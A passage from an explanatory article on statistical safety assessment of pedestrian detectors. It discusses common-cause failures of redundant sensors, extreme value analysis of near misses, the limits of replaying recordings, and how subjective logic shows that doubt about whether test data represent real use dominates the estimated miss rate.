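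Redundant sensors appear to reduce the amount of testing even further. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,400, independently, both miss the same one in 5×10⁻⁷ of encounters. Testing each sensor then takes about 5,200 encounters instead of millions. But as with the runway system's cameras, a shared cause can make both sensors fail together. If fog makes both sensors miss a pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000, which is 20 times the limit, a test of 5,200 encounters has only a 5% chance of including such a case. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

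Betschinske and colleagues also consider extreme value analysis, which uses near misses to estimate how often collisions will occur. Researchers who applied it to recorded traffic got results consistent with accident statistics, and they needed far less driving than a test without failures does. However, their estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness to a collision. The method also assumes that near misses become rarer in a regular way as they get closer to a collision. This might not hold for a detector that usually finds pedestrians early but never recognises one type of clothing, because it could produce few near misses before its first collision.

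Replaying old recordings can reduce the test driving needed after a software change, but not after a change of camera or mounting position. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace field testing.

### Subjective logic

All these calculations depend on judgements about whether the data are relevant. Subjective logic is a way to include such doubts explicitly. It describes a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the usual rule is

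belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After 15,000 encounters without a miss, the uncertainty about whether the detector will succeed in the next one is only 0.00013. Suppose the assessor has a belief of 0.99 that the test data represent real use, and the remaining 0.01 is uncertainty. Multiplying the two beliefs gives 0.98987, and the uncertainty rises to about 0.01. If the assessor splits that uncertainty equally between success and failure, the expected miss rate is 0.5%, or 25 times the budget for signs. Testing a hundred times more encounters would hardly change this rate, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the data represent real use.

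Pai reports that Burton, Herd and Zacchi used subjective logic in 2024 to assess whether a pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements. The approach avoids the need for a large volume of tests by assuming that experts can put meaningful numbers on their trust in the evidence. An assessor who trusted the data at 0.999 instead of 0.99 would get an expected miss rate about nine times lower, and hardly anyone can justify choosing one value over the other. Burton and colleagues also suggest that evaluating uncertainty in this way could help engineers set the target values, but Pai notes that they do not explain how.
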